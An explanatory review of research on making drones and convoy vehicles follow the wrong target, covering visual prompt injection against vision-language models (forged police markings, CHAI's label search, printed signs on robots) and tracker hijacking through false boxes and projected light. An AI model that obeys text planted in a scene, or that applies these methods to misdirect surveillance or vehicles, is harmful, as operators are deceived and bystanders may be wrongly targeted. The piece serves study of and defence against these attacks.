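# How autonomous following systems can be made to follow the wrong vehicle

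## How a drone or vehicle is told what to follow

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) asked a police drone's vision software to find one Santa Cruz Police Department patrol car. The software accepted a black civilian sports car on which they had put a written police marking. Without the marking, it had answered "No" for both the civilian car and an unmarked police cruiser in the same scene. The test used still pictures from a driving simulator, with no drone in flight.

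A following system is software that keeps a drone or ground vehicle at a chosen position relative to a moving object, without a person steering. Consumer drones use it to film people and cars. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports that police departments in the United States already track individuals with such drones. Some military convoys use a ground version, in which unmanned vehicles follow a manned one. The lead vehicle is the one an operator has told the system to follow, whether it heads a convoy or flees from the police. A decoy is another vehicle or person that an attacker gets the system to mistake for its target.

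### From an instruction to a moving aircraft

Following begins when an operator specifies a target. In CloudTrack, the drone software in the patrol-car test, the operator describes the target in words. Blei, Krawez and colleagues (*CloudTrack*, 2024) built it for search and rescue, where searchers may know only that a missing man wears a grey shirt, or that someone last saw him in a red car near a forest. Many following systems have fewer parts, but CloudTrack keeps nearly every step separate, which makes the sequence easy to see.

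Next, the drone sends a camera picture to a server, where an object detector draws a box around each possible target. The detector works well with a broad word such as "person" but poorly with more detailed descriptions. When given a description of an injured man in a grey shirt, it boxes every person in the picture, so Blei and colleagues give it only the broad word.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, chooses among the candidates. The server cuts out each box with a small margin around it and prompts the model to judge whether the object fits the full description. This step produced many errors even when nobody interfered. On aerial photographs of actors in a natural setting, the best of the four models overall (GPT4-mini) reached an average precision of 75% for any person, 52% for a person in a grey shirt and 38% for a person who might be injured. Average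 precision falls when the system misses people or marks the wrong ones. For an image of an unhurt child standing alone, the model recommended sending help. Blei and colleagues had instructed it to answer yes in uncertain cases, which is sensible if someone may die after a miss, but much less so for choosing which car the police should pursue. The scores date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

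The vision-language model needed about two seconds for each candidate and about seven for an average picture, which is too slow for steering a drone. Once the model has approved a candidate, a lightweight tracker on board the drone follows the box from frame to frame. The system checks the target's identity at the start and again only after losing it. Between those checks, it only verifies that the object in each new frame continues the object in the previous one.

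Trackers are either single-object or multi-object. A single-object tracker stores a picture of the chosen object and searches each new frame for the region that most resembles it, giving several candidate regions a confidence score and choosing the highest. A multi-object tracker detects all the objects in each frame and gives each one a number that should stay with it. The difficult part is association, which decides which detection in the new frame belongs to which numbered object. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tracker predicts where each object's box should now be, assuming steady motion, and then pairs predictions with detections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Some multi-object trackers also use re-identification, which recognises an individual vehicle or person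 again by its appearance. Identifying features are often missing because of the camera angle, low resolution, or because the object is a vehicle and has no face.

Look-alikes thus tend to mislead single-object trackers, while unexpected movements tend to mislead multi-object trackers. Both types assume that an object shifts only a little, and smoothly, between one frame and the next, a weakness that *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) exploits. It is unclear which type matters more in practice. Li and colleagues describe single-object trackers as the usual choice for following a target, whereas Wang and colleagues write that most surveillance systems use multi-object trackers.

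When a building, tree or truck hides the target, the system has to find it again. The American drone maker Skydio, in its beta release note, describes its Shadow function as a way to keep a consistent visual lock on people and vehicles. When something blocks the view, Shadow tries for about five seconds to predict where the subject will reappear, which works if the subject keeps a roughly constant velocity. Skydio warns that Shadow "may mistakenly jump tracks" during this time if a similar subject comes into view. CloudTrack queries its server again when the tracker's confidence falls below a threshold, and if several candidates pass, it chooses the one closest in position and size to the last known bounding box. Both methods favour objects near the target's expected position, so they could select a decoy there.

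The last step is steering. An ordinary camera doesn't measure distance directly, so most drones use the size of the target's box instead. The drone moves sideways, turns or changes height to keep the box in the middle of the frame. It flies forward when the box shrinks and backward when the box grows. Xie and colleagues call this the most widely adopted strategy in real systems, and it is attractive because the camera is already on board. But it makes the drone's distance depend on the tracker's output, so anyone who can make the box smaller can draw the drone closer. In Shadow, for example, the drone keeps the viewing distance it had when the operator switched following on, and it stops approaching when it would have to look down too steeply.

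Since CloudTrack, researchers have started to merge all these steps. In *UAV-Track VLA*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes an instruction in words, the last four camera frames, and the drone's speed and rate of turn. It outputs an estimate of the target's position and the drone's next 25 small movements, and each round takes about 0.06 seconds. In simulation, with no attacker present, it kept track of a distant pedestrian in 62% of attempts. A merged model has no separate step for checking a candidate's identity, but another program could help with this check by comparing the model's position estimate with outside information.

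### Pointing, describing and radio identities

The simplest way to choose a target is to select it in the camera image. On a current DJI consumer drone, according to DroneXL's *DJI Mini 5 Pro Focus Track User Guide (POI, Spotlight and ActiveTrack)* (2025), the drone marks the vehicles it detects and the user taps one or draws a box around it. The operator of a Skydio drone similarly clicks on a box. According to DJI's developer documentation for older models, the drone hovers and tracks the target with its camera until the user confirms that the box surrounds the right object, and only then starts to follow it. Two of those models require this confirmation only before the drone circles the target.

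When a user points out the car to follow, recognition is left to that person, who may know the car from a radio call, from the driver or from having watched it for ten minutes. A false marking on another car can deceive the user, but it has no effect on the software at this stage. The software stores a picture and a position but no record of why this car was the right one, so if it loses track of the car, nothing in its memory distinguishes the target from a similar car nearby. DJI's older software stops following when its confidence drops, and either reports that the target is lost or asks the user to confirm it again. This doesn't help when the tracker is following the wrong car with high confidence, and the user then has to notice the mistake and stop the mission by hand.

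An operator who describes a target in words, rather than pointing to it, can start the search before the target is in view and direct several aircraft with one sentence. *UAVGENT* (2026) simulates a police pursuit in which an officer uses ordinary language to command a team of drones to follow a group of suspects' cars in a grid formation. But a description fits every object that has the described features. A search for a red SUV may lead to the wrong one even without an attacker, and an attacker who knows or guesses the description can make another vehicle fit it. The marking in the patrol-car test worked this way. It is an example of visual prompt injection, which is text placed in a scene so that a vision-language model that reads it gives the answer an attacker wants. A better tracker does not correct this kind of error, because it follows the wrong car more reliably.

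Some systems identify the leader by radio rather than by its appearance. In ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for drones and ground vehicles, the operator enters the lead vehicle's system number, and ArduPilot's *Follow Mode* instructions require the leader to send its position by telemetry. PX4, another open autopilot, has a similar function. Its *Follow-Me Mode (Multicopter)* page describes a drone that holds its place relative to any system broadcasting its own position in the right format. In Kratos' *M-PAK Leader/Follower System* for military convoys, a manned vehicle transmits its speed, heading and position to unmanned followers over a dedicated radio link. Skydio sells a version called Scout for its X10D drone, which follows the satellite position of the operator's hand controller. Skydio suggests using it, for example, to keep the drone ahead of a moving convoy.

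Paint, labels and look-alikes cannot deceive a follower of this kind, because it does not look at the lead vehicle. It can still go wrong if a message is missing, satellite reception is poor, a number is entered wrongly or a position is false. Makers have sensible rules for missing data. Scout either cancels or hovers until reception returns, as the operator prefers. In the ground-vehicle version of ArduPilot's *Follow Mode*, when the leader changes, the follower discards all its data on the old leader and stands still until it receives data from the new one. False data are harder to deal with, because a number and a set of coordinates do not show which physical vehicle they came from. A follower that relies on them alone will go wherever the coordinates lead.

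Some products combine two methods. With the Beacon, a hand-held device for an older Skydio drone, the drone follows a person by sight and switches to the device's satellite position when trees block its view. A small icon marks an "ambiguous" state, in which the drone has picked one person out of a group but the match is uncertain. If the drone has locked onto the wrong subject, the user can, according to the manual, walk away from the others, move the drone directly in front of themselves, or select themselves on the phone. These methods all depend on a person who carries the device and wants the drone to follow.

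### Targets that cooperate and targets that do not

A cooperating target can help prove its identity. A convoy leader can report its position or answer a coded question by radio, and its driver can tell the crew behind that something is wrong. The follower can then compare two independent sources, such as where its camera sees the leader and where the leader reports itself to be. If they disagree, the follower has a reason to stop.

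A fleeing suspect offers no such help. The drone has only its own observations and whatever the officers know, and the software can test only whether those observations are consistent over time. A decoy that smoothly takes the target's place may pass that test. Targets in police work can sometimes cooperate, though. The car in the opening case belonged to the police, who could have fitted it with a transmitter, but the software used only its image, so the car had no way to identify itself.

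A valid radio message proves at most that the sender holds the right credentials. The follower must still confirm that the sender is the vehicle its sensors detect ahead.

### Mistaken, switched and lost targets

In a misidentification, the system accepts the wrong object at the outset, as in the patrol-car test. In a target switch, it starts with the right object, then stops following it and steadily follows a decoy. In a target loss, it stops following the target and follows nothing. Better recognition helps against misidentification, but switches and losses happen during tracking, after the system has recognized the target, so they need other remedies.

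Published figures sometimes combine target switches with target losses. Li and colleagues, who use sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera mount, report that they corrupted the tracking in 93.6% of simulated trials. The drone switched targets in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in 18.6%, so the total overstates the rate of hijacking. The term "ID switch" can also mislead, because researchers commonly count one whenever a multi-object tracker gives an object a new number, even if the old number disappears. If number 7 disappears, a drone following it loses its target. The drone follows a decoy only if number 7 passes to another object, which Wang and colleagues call an ID transfer.

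An attacker may want to cause a switch for either of two reasons. In a takeover, the follower leaves its legitimate target, such as its owner, for an object the attacker controls, and the attacker can then lead it away. In an escape, the follower is tracking the attacker and switches to someone else. Li and colleagues define both and count them together because the tracker makes the same mistake in each. A takeover requires a switch, but an attacker trying to escape can also succeed if the follower simply loses track of them.

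If a suspect makes the drone lose its target, the operator can select the suspect again and resume, as Xie and colleagues point out. If the drone switches to another target instead, the operator may take longer to notice, because the drone still appears to be following something. A switch can also harm a bystander, who Wang and colleagues say could be wrongly accused if the tracker gives them the suspect's number. Xie and colleagues developed a different kind of attack, in which the drone keeps following the right target but comes dangerously close to it.

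### What a test can establish

Results depend a good deal on how much the experimenters let the attacker know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the inner workings of the attacked software, while a black-box attacker has none. Xie and colleagues argue that even a white-box attacker is realistic, because anyone can buy the same drone and take its software apart. A black-box attack can still be hard to carry out. The attacker in the patrol-car test cannot see inside the vision-language model, but can send it trial questions and knows the instructions that the drone's designers gave it. Li and colleagues' attacker needs no knowledge of the tracking program, but does need an identical camera mount to study beforehand, sensors that watch the scene and, in the main version of the attack, physical access to the drone.

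It also matters whether a test runs in a closed loop, where the system's output moves the vehicle and so changes what its camera sees next. A recorded video stays the same whatever the tracker decides. In flight, a drone that starts turning towards a decoy may push the true target out of view and make a brief error permanent. But the new viewpoint may also make the attack fail. Xie and colleagues criticize earlier work on tracking attacks for leaving out this feedback.

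Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurred. The definition of that outcome varies by study. Burbano and colleagues count a particular answer to a picture, while Wang and colleagues count a number that has passed to another object, so two rates of 90% may describe quite different events.

Image tests provide the evidence that is easiest to gather, and experimenters can repeat them under many views and weather conditions. They show whether the recognition step gives a wrong answer. The patrol-car test shows that a label can make CloudTrack's vision-language model mistake a decoy for the target. The test did not include the tracker or the steering, which determine whether a drone would then have followed that car for a mile.

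Simulations can run the whole chain in a closed loop hundreds of times and record every object's true position. Their value depends on how accurately they reproduce cameras, traffic and aircraft. Li and colleagues made their simulator more realistic by measuring how real camera mounts respond to sound and including those measurements. Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as failed if the target stays out of range or out of sight for too long. This is a reasonable test of tracking, but it doesn't distinguish a drone that lost its target from one that followed another.

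Only flight trials test a manufacturer's own software in real light and wind, and with real delays. These trials usually cover few places and few runs, and the target is often a person on foot. Xie and colleagues, for example, focus on drones that follow people from within 20 metres. Such results may not apply to a car on a motorway that a police drone tracks from much farther away.

Mathematical analysis is most useful for platoons, which are convoys whose vehicles keep their spacing automatically, usually with the help of radio messages. A proof can show that a spacing error stays within a certain limit, or that an attacker can push it beyond that limit, whenever the proof's assumptions hold. Trials are needed to check whether real trucks and radios satisfy those assumptions.

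Only records from police forces, armies and road agencies can show whether these attacks have happened outside experiments, and how often following systems fail without an attacker. Those records depend on somebody noticing the attack or failure. A drone that switches to a similar car after an underpass is failing in a way that Skydio's instructions warn about, so an operator would have little reason to record it as an attack.

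## Image tests in which a written label makes a decoy pass as the target

The marking in the patrol-car test had to fool only one part of CloudTrack, the vision-language model that decides whether a candidate fits the operator's description. CloudTrack relies heavily on this model to tell similar objects apart. On eight search tasks, such as finding people in blue shirts or people lying down, Blei and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 30% with the object detector alone and 49% when GPT4-mini checked the detector's boxes. An attacker who controls the model's answer therefore controls the step that separates the wanted car from other cars.

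### The decision that a label attacks

CloudTrack's model judges each cropped picture separately, so a decoy can pass even if the real target would be a better match. Cropping probably also helps a false label work. Blei and colleagues crop because vision-language models do badly with small objects in large pictures, but a crop that makes a car easier to judge also makes the writing on it easier to read.

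One wrong identification can keep the drone on a decoy for some time, because the tracker follows an approved object until a human reviews the find. The harm from a false label therefore depends on how soon and how carefully someone checks the picture.

Burbano and colleagues introduce their attack with a cartoon in which a masked figure holds up a sign ordering a police drone to reboot. UC Santa Cruz's news account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), reproduces the cartoon. In CloudTrack as Blei and colleagues describe it, such an order could not reach the flight controls, because the software only checks whether the model has confirmed a candidate. A drone that lets the model plan its flight would be more exposed. The CloudTrack experiments tested only whether a label could change the model's answer from "no" to "yes".

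*QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against misleading text in pictures, distinguishes text that a model treats as evidence about the scene from text that redirects the model as an instruction. The term visual prompt injection covers both. The police marking is false evidence. It contains no instruction, and it seems to help the model do what the operator asked.

Researchers have known about this weakness since 2021. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing it. They found that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP, a model that matches pictures to phrases, classify the object as whatever was written on the label. Other researchers later traced the effect to certain parts of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about the written word into the final comparison. Tests on a benchmark called SCAM later showed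 an average accuracy drop of 26% across 99 vision-language models, so the problem extends well beyond CloudTrack.

But a police marking on a black car, unlike a wrong name stuck on a household object, contradicts very little of what anybody can see. People also recognise a city's patrol cars largely by the writing on them, so a model that ignored the writing could hardly answer the question. In the opening example, the model reasonably rejected the unmarked cruiser because nothing visible tied the car to Santa Cruz. It accepted the sports car by similar reasoning, but the evidence was forged. Text filters would not easily solve this, because erasing the writing would also make a genuine patrol car unrecognisable.

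The result may not hold for descriptions that don't involve writing. If an officer asks for a red SUV, a label on a blue one would have to make the model match it despite its colour. The work on CLIP suggests this can happen, but Burbano and colleagues did not test it on CloudTrack.

### How CHAI finds a label

CHAI, short for command hijacking against embodied AI, is a method for finding text that works on many pictures. An attacker who labels a car doesn't know from what height or angle the drone will photograph it. *SceneTAP* (2024), an older method, avoids this problem by designing a separate text for each picture, with a language model choosing the words and where to put them. That suits an attacker who already has the exact picture, which is unlikely with a moving drone. Burbano and colleagues instead look for one label that succeeds on as many pictures as possible:

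maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ], for i = 1, …, n

Here π is the label's design, including its wording and appearance. The function g adds the label to picture Iᵢ, and the model f then answers the fixed question p about the altered picture. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is yᵢ, the one the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of pictures on which the attack works, and dividing it by n gives the attack success rate. For CloudTrack, the attacker wants the model to answer that the decoy is a Santa Cruz police car.

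CHAI searches in two stages because testing every phrase in every colour would take far too many queries. In the first stage, a separate language model is given the task and the instructions that the drone's designers gave to the attacked model, and it suggests short phrases. CHAI adds each phrase to the pictures in plain, high-contrast colours, records how often it works, and reports the result to the language model to improve the next suggestion. This stage produces a list of ten phrases.

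The second stage searches over wording and colour together, because a phrase that fails in one colour may succeed in another. In a driving example, a one-word sign failed to make the model drive on past pedestrians, then succeeded after a slight change of colour. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which starts with a random sample in which all combinations are equally likely, keeps the best performers and draws the next sample mostly from combinations like them. After several rounds, the search concentrates on a small group of designs.

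CHAI is a black-box attack, but Burbano and colleagues also tried a white-box version on InternVL, an openly available model, and it performed about the same, so hiding a model's internals would give little protection. Keeping the description secret might help more, since the search for the police marking used the leaked wording of the request. Burbano and colleagues argue that an attacker could find a system's standing instructions in product documentation, but a description that an officer enters during a pursuit would be harder to learn.

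### What the patrol-car pictures measured

Burbano and colleagues made the aerial pictures in CARLA, a driving simulator, along a randomised flight path that varied the drone's position and camera angle. They marked the decoy's place in each picture by hand and added the text digitally. They then tested the label on the pictures that CHAI had used to design it and on new ones. For CloudTrack's vision-language model, they used either GPT-4o from OpenAI or InternVL2.5 8B, which is small enough to run on a local computer. The success rates below are from the current version of the paper.

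| Pictures and label | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures used to build the attack, no label | 0% | 14.5% |
| Pictures used to build the attack, SceneTAP label | 77.0% | 42.5% |
| Pictures used to build the attack, CHAI label | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| New pictures, no label | 0% | 15.0% |
| New pictures, CHAI label | 91.0% | 66.5% |

With GPT-4o, the label worked almost as well on new pictures as on old ones. This matters more than the 92% itself, because an attacker could prepare the label without knowing the drone's exact viewpoint. With InternVL, the label's success rate fell by 26 points on new pictures. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading of text, which would mean that models that read better are easier to deceive in this way, but they did not test that explanation separately.

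InternVL also mistook an ordinary car for a police car in about one in seven new pictures when there was no attacker. This rate per picture can understate how often a whole search goes wrong, because a drone takes many pictures during a search. If the errors were independent, five pictures of the same innocent car would produce at least one false match 56% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because pictures of one car resemble each other.

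Burbano and colleagues reported 95.5% for GPT-4o on this test in the first version of the paper, for both old and new pictures. The results in the current version are 92.0% and 91.0%, but its introduction still gives 95.5%, as does UC Santa Cruz's account. The correction makes little practical difference for GPT-4o. SceneTAP's figure against InternVL fell much more, from 82.5% to 42.5%, which widened CHAI's lead over the older method from 10 points to 50. That comparison deserves some caution until somebody repeats it.

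Small differences between these figures mean little. Burbano and colleagues collected just over a hundred pictures for all their tasks together, and they report a spread of about 10 points either way for InternVL on the new patrol-car pictures. When they added artificial rain to the pictures, GPT-4o's rate dropped to 80% and InternVL's rose to 76.5%. The rise may well be chance, since it is hard to see why rain would help a painted word deceive a model.

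#### Acceptance of a decoy, with no target to choose

According to the paper's description of the data, the scored pictures showed either two dark cars, which look somewhat more like police cars, or two light ones, which don't. None of the pictures contained a real police car, so the right answer was always that neither car belonged to the police. Burbano and colleagues deliberately chose ordinary cars to show that the label works even on a vehicle with no other police features. The rates therefore measure how often the model accepts a decoy, not how often CloudTrack would prefer a decoy to the real target.

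The example with the unmarked cruiser comes closer to testing a choice between two cars, but it is a single scene, and the cruiser lacked the markings the operator had asked for. If a properly marked patrol car had stood beside the decoy, the model might well have accepted both, because it evaluates each car separately. CloudTrack's rule for choosing among several matches applies only after it has lost a target, and Blei and colleagues give no such rule for the first selection. If the model accepted both cars, the drone's choice could therefore depend on something incidental, such as which one it saw first.

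This limits the result less than it may seem to, because a drone searching a city for one car will usually see many scenes without that car. If it finds the decoy first and accepts it, it never has to choose between the decoy and the target. The label would be much less useful once the tracker is following the right car, because CloudTrack doesn't query the model again until the tracker loses its target.

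Unlike many attacks on image recognition, CHAI uses text that people can read, so an officer reviewing the drone's picture can see it. A crude sign on a sports car would probably look suspicious, but a convincing copy of a patrol car's paintwork might fool the officer as well as the model. Burbano and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

### Wording, colour and the older method

Burbano and colleagues tested how much each part of CHAI contributes by removing one part at a time. When they kept the phrases from the first stage but used plain colours, the label still succeeded in 86.5% of pictures with GPT-4o and 84.8% with InternVL. When they used a poor phrase and let the search tune its colours, success with GPT-4o fell to 0%. Good wording in plain colours accounts for nearly all of the 92% success rate, and tuning the colours adds about five points, which is close to the spread in the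 data.

An ordinary attacker who wrote something sensible on a car would probably succeed much more often than the 0% suggests. For this comparison, Burbano and colleagues took a phrase from SceneTAP in a case where SceneTAP had failed to find the best wording. SceneTAP's own labels, chosen separately for each picture, deceived GPT-4o in 77.0% of the pictures. The police marking also closely follows the operator's request, so many people would have thought of it without a search algorithm.

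The poor phrase also serves as a control. It shows that GPT-4o was confused by what the words meant, not merely by the presence of writing on a car. InternVL, however, accepted the decoy in 40.5% of pictures with the poor phrase, against 14.5% with no label. For that model, a good part of the effect seems to come from having any text on the car, or at least text loosely related to the request.

The meaning of the words also mattered in another comparison. Burbano and colleagues designed a pattern without readable words to make a drone choose the wrong roof for an emergency landing. It worked in 10% of trials when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in 40% when it covered 64%, an impractical size. This test used LLaVA, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for GPT-4o. Patterns are a more serious threat to trackers, which compare appearances and don't read text.

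Colour had a much larger effect on the landing task than on the patrol car task. In the landing task, good wording in plain colours misled GPT-4o in 25.5% of pictures, and tuning the colours raised the rate to 72.8%. Burbano and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that a marking on a car is direct evidence of which car it is, whereas a sign on a crowded roof has to outweigh the evidence of the people standing around it.

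Knowing the view in advance helped the attacker in the landing task. When CHAI designed a separate sign for each picture, as SceneTAP does, success rose to 84.4%. But those signs worked in only 48.4% of new pictures, compared with 71.4% for the sign CHAI designed for many views at once. The sign designed for many views is more relevant to a drone circling a car, because the drone sees the car from constantly changing angles.

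In SceneTAP's own evaluation on ordinary questions about pictures, openly available models gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 26.0% of cases without any attack and in 56.6% with SceneTAP's text, averaged over several models and sets of questions. The patrol-car rates are higher, perhaps because a yes-or-no question about identity, in a case where text is normally the best evidence, suits the attacker so well.

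### Signs in front of moving machines

Burbano and colleagues tested flight only in emergency landings in the AirSim simulator, so no drone followed a decoy. The drone had to choose between a clear roof and a neighbouring one covered in debris. It landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there labelled it safe, even though the light, height and viewing angle kept changing.

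This closed-loop test shows that a model's wrong answer can affect where an aircraft goes. But landing is easier to attack than following. The roof stays still, and the drone picks one place and approaches it, so the sign grows in its view. A decoy car keeps moving, and CloudTrack's tracker would still have to keep track of it through traffic.

Burbano and colleagues tested physical signs on a small robot car in a university corridor. They placed a second robot car in its path, so that the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs that CHAI had designed and photographed them with the robot's camera, in good and poor light and from different positions. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the car ahead, 92.5% with the sign standing to one side, and 4.3% without a sign. InternVL was again harder to mislead, with rates of 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4% in the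 same three conditions.

The patrol-car test left open whether text that works when a computer pastes it into a picture also works when it is printed on paper and seen through a real lens. In these trials it did, at short range. But the robot's task was to stop or proceed, not to follow anything. The trials also did not test long distances. A drone may view a car from a hundred metres away, where a word on the roof covers few pixels, and a corridor test can't show whether the model could still read it. Burbano and colleagues also removed the sign-bearing objects in the trials without an attack. A blank or irrelevant sign would have been a better comparison, because it would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of an unfamiliar object in the corridor.

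In its explanations from the corridor, GPT-4o noted the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then concluded that the sign suggested it was safe to move forward. These explanations may not match how the model reached its answer, but if they do, it recognised the danger and gave the sign more weight.

CHAI misled GPT-4o in 81.8% of cases when the model answered questions from DriveLM, a driving system built on a vision-language model, about photographs of real streets with text added digitally. In one additional example, GPT-4o obeyed a genuine stop sign when it was the only text in view, but recommended turning left once the attacker's sign was added. This single scene is the closest any CHAI test comes to comparing the effects of true and false text. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, with one example of each, so bystanders might not understand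 a sign that the model can read.

### Newer models and later attacks

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the CloudTrack test with a newer model. Later studies have tested misleading text on other models and tasks. Their results differ, mainly because the studies set different tasks.

Earlier work assumed that the attacker knows the user's question. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. They put printed text on ordinary objects without sending the attacked system any trial questions. They chose text in advance that models read and responded to reliably, and placed it where it was likely to draw a model's attention. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated trials, on tasks that included answering questions, planning and navigation.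 On a real ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded in over 80% of trials, despite motion blur and changes in distance, lighting and text rotation.

These results make it more plausible that a sign would survive outdoor conditions, but they are weaker evidence that it could make a decoy pass as the target. If an attacker doesn't know whether the police are looking for a patrol car or a red SUV, a false marking can match the description only by luck. The attacker would need text that instructs the model to accept the car regardless of the description. Ling and colleagues show that instructions of this general kind can work on other tasks. CloudTrack's model might respond to one, but the published tests on it used a marking that matched a known request.

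In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks in which a sign in the scene conflicted with the user's request. Some signs were helpful, such as a notice that a microwave oven was out of use, while others tried to induce a harmful action. The models could read the signs well but often did not act on them, and visual signals affected fewer than 10% of decisions. Models with better spatial perception were a worrying exception, since they gave harmful signs priority over helpful ones.

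Chang and colleagues also argue that CHAI shows that a model can be tricked when it answers a question about a picture, but not whether the model would let a sign overrule its user when it plans actions. This is a fair criticism for a robot that plans its own movements, but it applies much less to CloudTrack, where the answer to a question about a picture decides which car the drone follows. A false police marking also appears to satisfy the user's request, so the low rates for signs that contradict the user are weak evidence about how well such a label would work.

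The wider literature has moved mostly towards robots and navigation. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists *Extended to Reality* and *PINA* among CHAI's successors. *Extended to Reality* puts misleading prompts into three-dimensional environments, and *PINA* targets navigation agents. Both were tested in simulation. A third attack, *RIPA*, reached an experimental robot system through sound, text in front of its camera, and data from its laser scanner.

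Newer models could be better or worse at the patrol-car task. They can probably read markings from farther away, but this applies equally to genuine and forged ones. Stronger reasoning might help a model identify a sports car as an unusual patrol car and request a second look. But some police forces use unusual cars, and a decoy of the right make and colour would remove that clue. Neither a model nor a person can distinguish a genuine marking from a good copy in a single picture.

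## Video and simulation tests in which a tracker moves to another vehicle

While a false label affects the choice of a target, other attacks affect the tracker that then follows it. Researchers have tested these attacks since 2019, mostly on recorded video and in simulators, and mostly on software for driverless cars and surveillance cameras. They often call the result "hijacking", but many tests did not measure whether the tracker moved to another vehicle or to empty road.

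### How a tracker passes a number from frame to frame

Multi-object trackers usually predict the position of each box with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a moving object from noisy measurements. In the trackers that Wang and colleagues describe, the state consists of the box's centre, size and shape, and how fast its position and size are changing. The filter assumes that these rates stay constant for one frame. If a car's box has been moving 10 pixels to the right per frame, the filter predicts that the next box will be 10 pixels further right.

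The tracker then scores every possible pairing of a predicted box with a detected one. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairings with the highest total score, giving each number to at most one detection. Each detection that receives a number updates that number's filter, and the tracker moves on to the next frame.

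Because the algorithm maximises the total, it can choose a wrong set of pairings even when every detection is correct. In a hypothetical example, two cars drive to the right in neighbouring lanes, and their boxes partly overlap in a roadside camera's image. Both boxes are 40 pixels wide and have the same height and vertical position, so only their horizontal positions matter. The filter predicts that the first car's box will be centred at 100 and the second car's at 120. But both cars brake, and the detector finds the first at 80 and the second at 100.

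Each car is 20 pixels short of its predicted position. Its predicted and actual boxes share a width of 20 pixels and together cover 60, so the score is 20/60, or 0.33.

| Pairing | First car's number | Second car's number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Crossed | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The tracker chooses the crossed pairing because the second car is exactly where the first car was expected to be. It therefore gives the first car's number to the second car. The first car may get a new number instead of the second car's, since trackers commonly reject pairings with too little overlap. A drone following the first car's number would now follow the second car, and the overlap score would not indicate the error.

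The error also tends to last. The filter for the first number now takes its measurements from the second car, so its next prediction will be close to that car. If both cars then drive on steadily, their positions alone won't reveal the mistake.

A real car cannot fall half a car's length short of its predicted position between two frames of ordinary video, because even at 100 km/h it travels less than a metre per frame at 30 frames per second. But the gap can build up while something hides both cars, because the filter continues to extrapolate at their old speed. About three-quarters of a second of hard braking while hidden by a parked lorry would be enough.

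The crossed pairing won only because both cars braked. If only the first had braked, the second would have matched its prediction perfectly, and the correct pairing would have won by 1.33 to 0.33. More generally, if one car manoeuvres, the other appears exactly where the filter predicted, and the tracker uses only overlap, the crossed pairing can at best tie with the correct one. This is because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do. An attacker who controls one car therefore needs some error in the prediction for the other. A small error may be enough when the two boxes nearly coincide, and such errors are common, because detectors place boxes imprecisely and one car often hides part of another.

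### False boxes and projected light

Early attacks on the cameras of driverless cars tried to stop the detector from detecting an object. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed that such attacks have little effect on a tracker. At 30 frames per second, with settings taken from earlier work, a tracker starts tracking an object only after detecting it for 6 frames, and keeps tracking it for 60 frames after it vanishes. To erase a car from the tracker's output, an attacker would have to fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames. Jia and colleagues calculated that this required a success rate above 98%, which no attack on detectors had come close to.

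In these tests, a false box did more damage than a missing one. The attack briefly removes the target's real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The false box overlaps the target's predicted position enough for the tracker to give it the target's ID number, but is far enough away to give the tracker's motion filter a false sideways velocity. When the interference stops, the predicted position keeps moving sideways, and the tracker no longer matches the real car to that ID.

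Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos. In ten clips, they tried to make a parked car seem to move into the road, and in the other ten, to make a moving car ahead seem to leave it. The attack needed two to three frames on average. When it lasted three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% of the time for an attack that only erased detections. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker's filter gave to new measurements.

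The attack succeeded in this test if the real car no longer matched any existing track number once the attack ended. A following system would then lose its target. The old number drifted away from the car, attached to no real object, until the tracker deleted it up to two seconds later. The tracker might have assigned that number to another car in its path, but Jia and colleagues did not test for this.

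In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) used projected light to attack single-object trackers in real scenes. Their attack, AttrackZone, works on Siamese trackers, a common type that maps the areas most likely to contain the target. The light changes this map so that the tracker's box moves to a place the attacker has chosen. On average, AttrackZone succeeded in 95.5% of tests on the trackers' original datasets, 91.1% of tests on simulated data, and between 80.8% and 89% of real-world tests. It took between 0.3 and 3 seconds on average.

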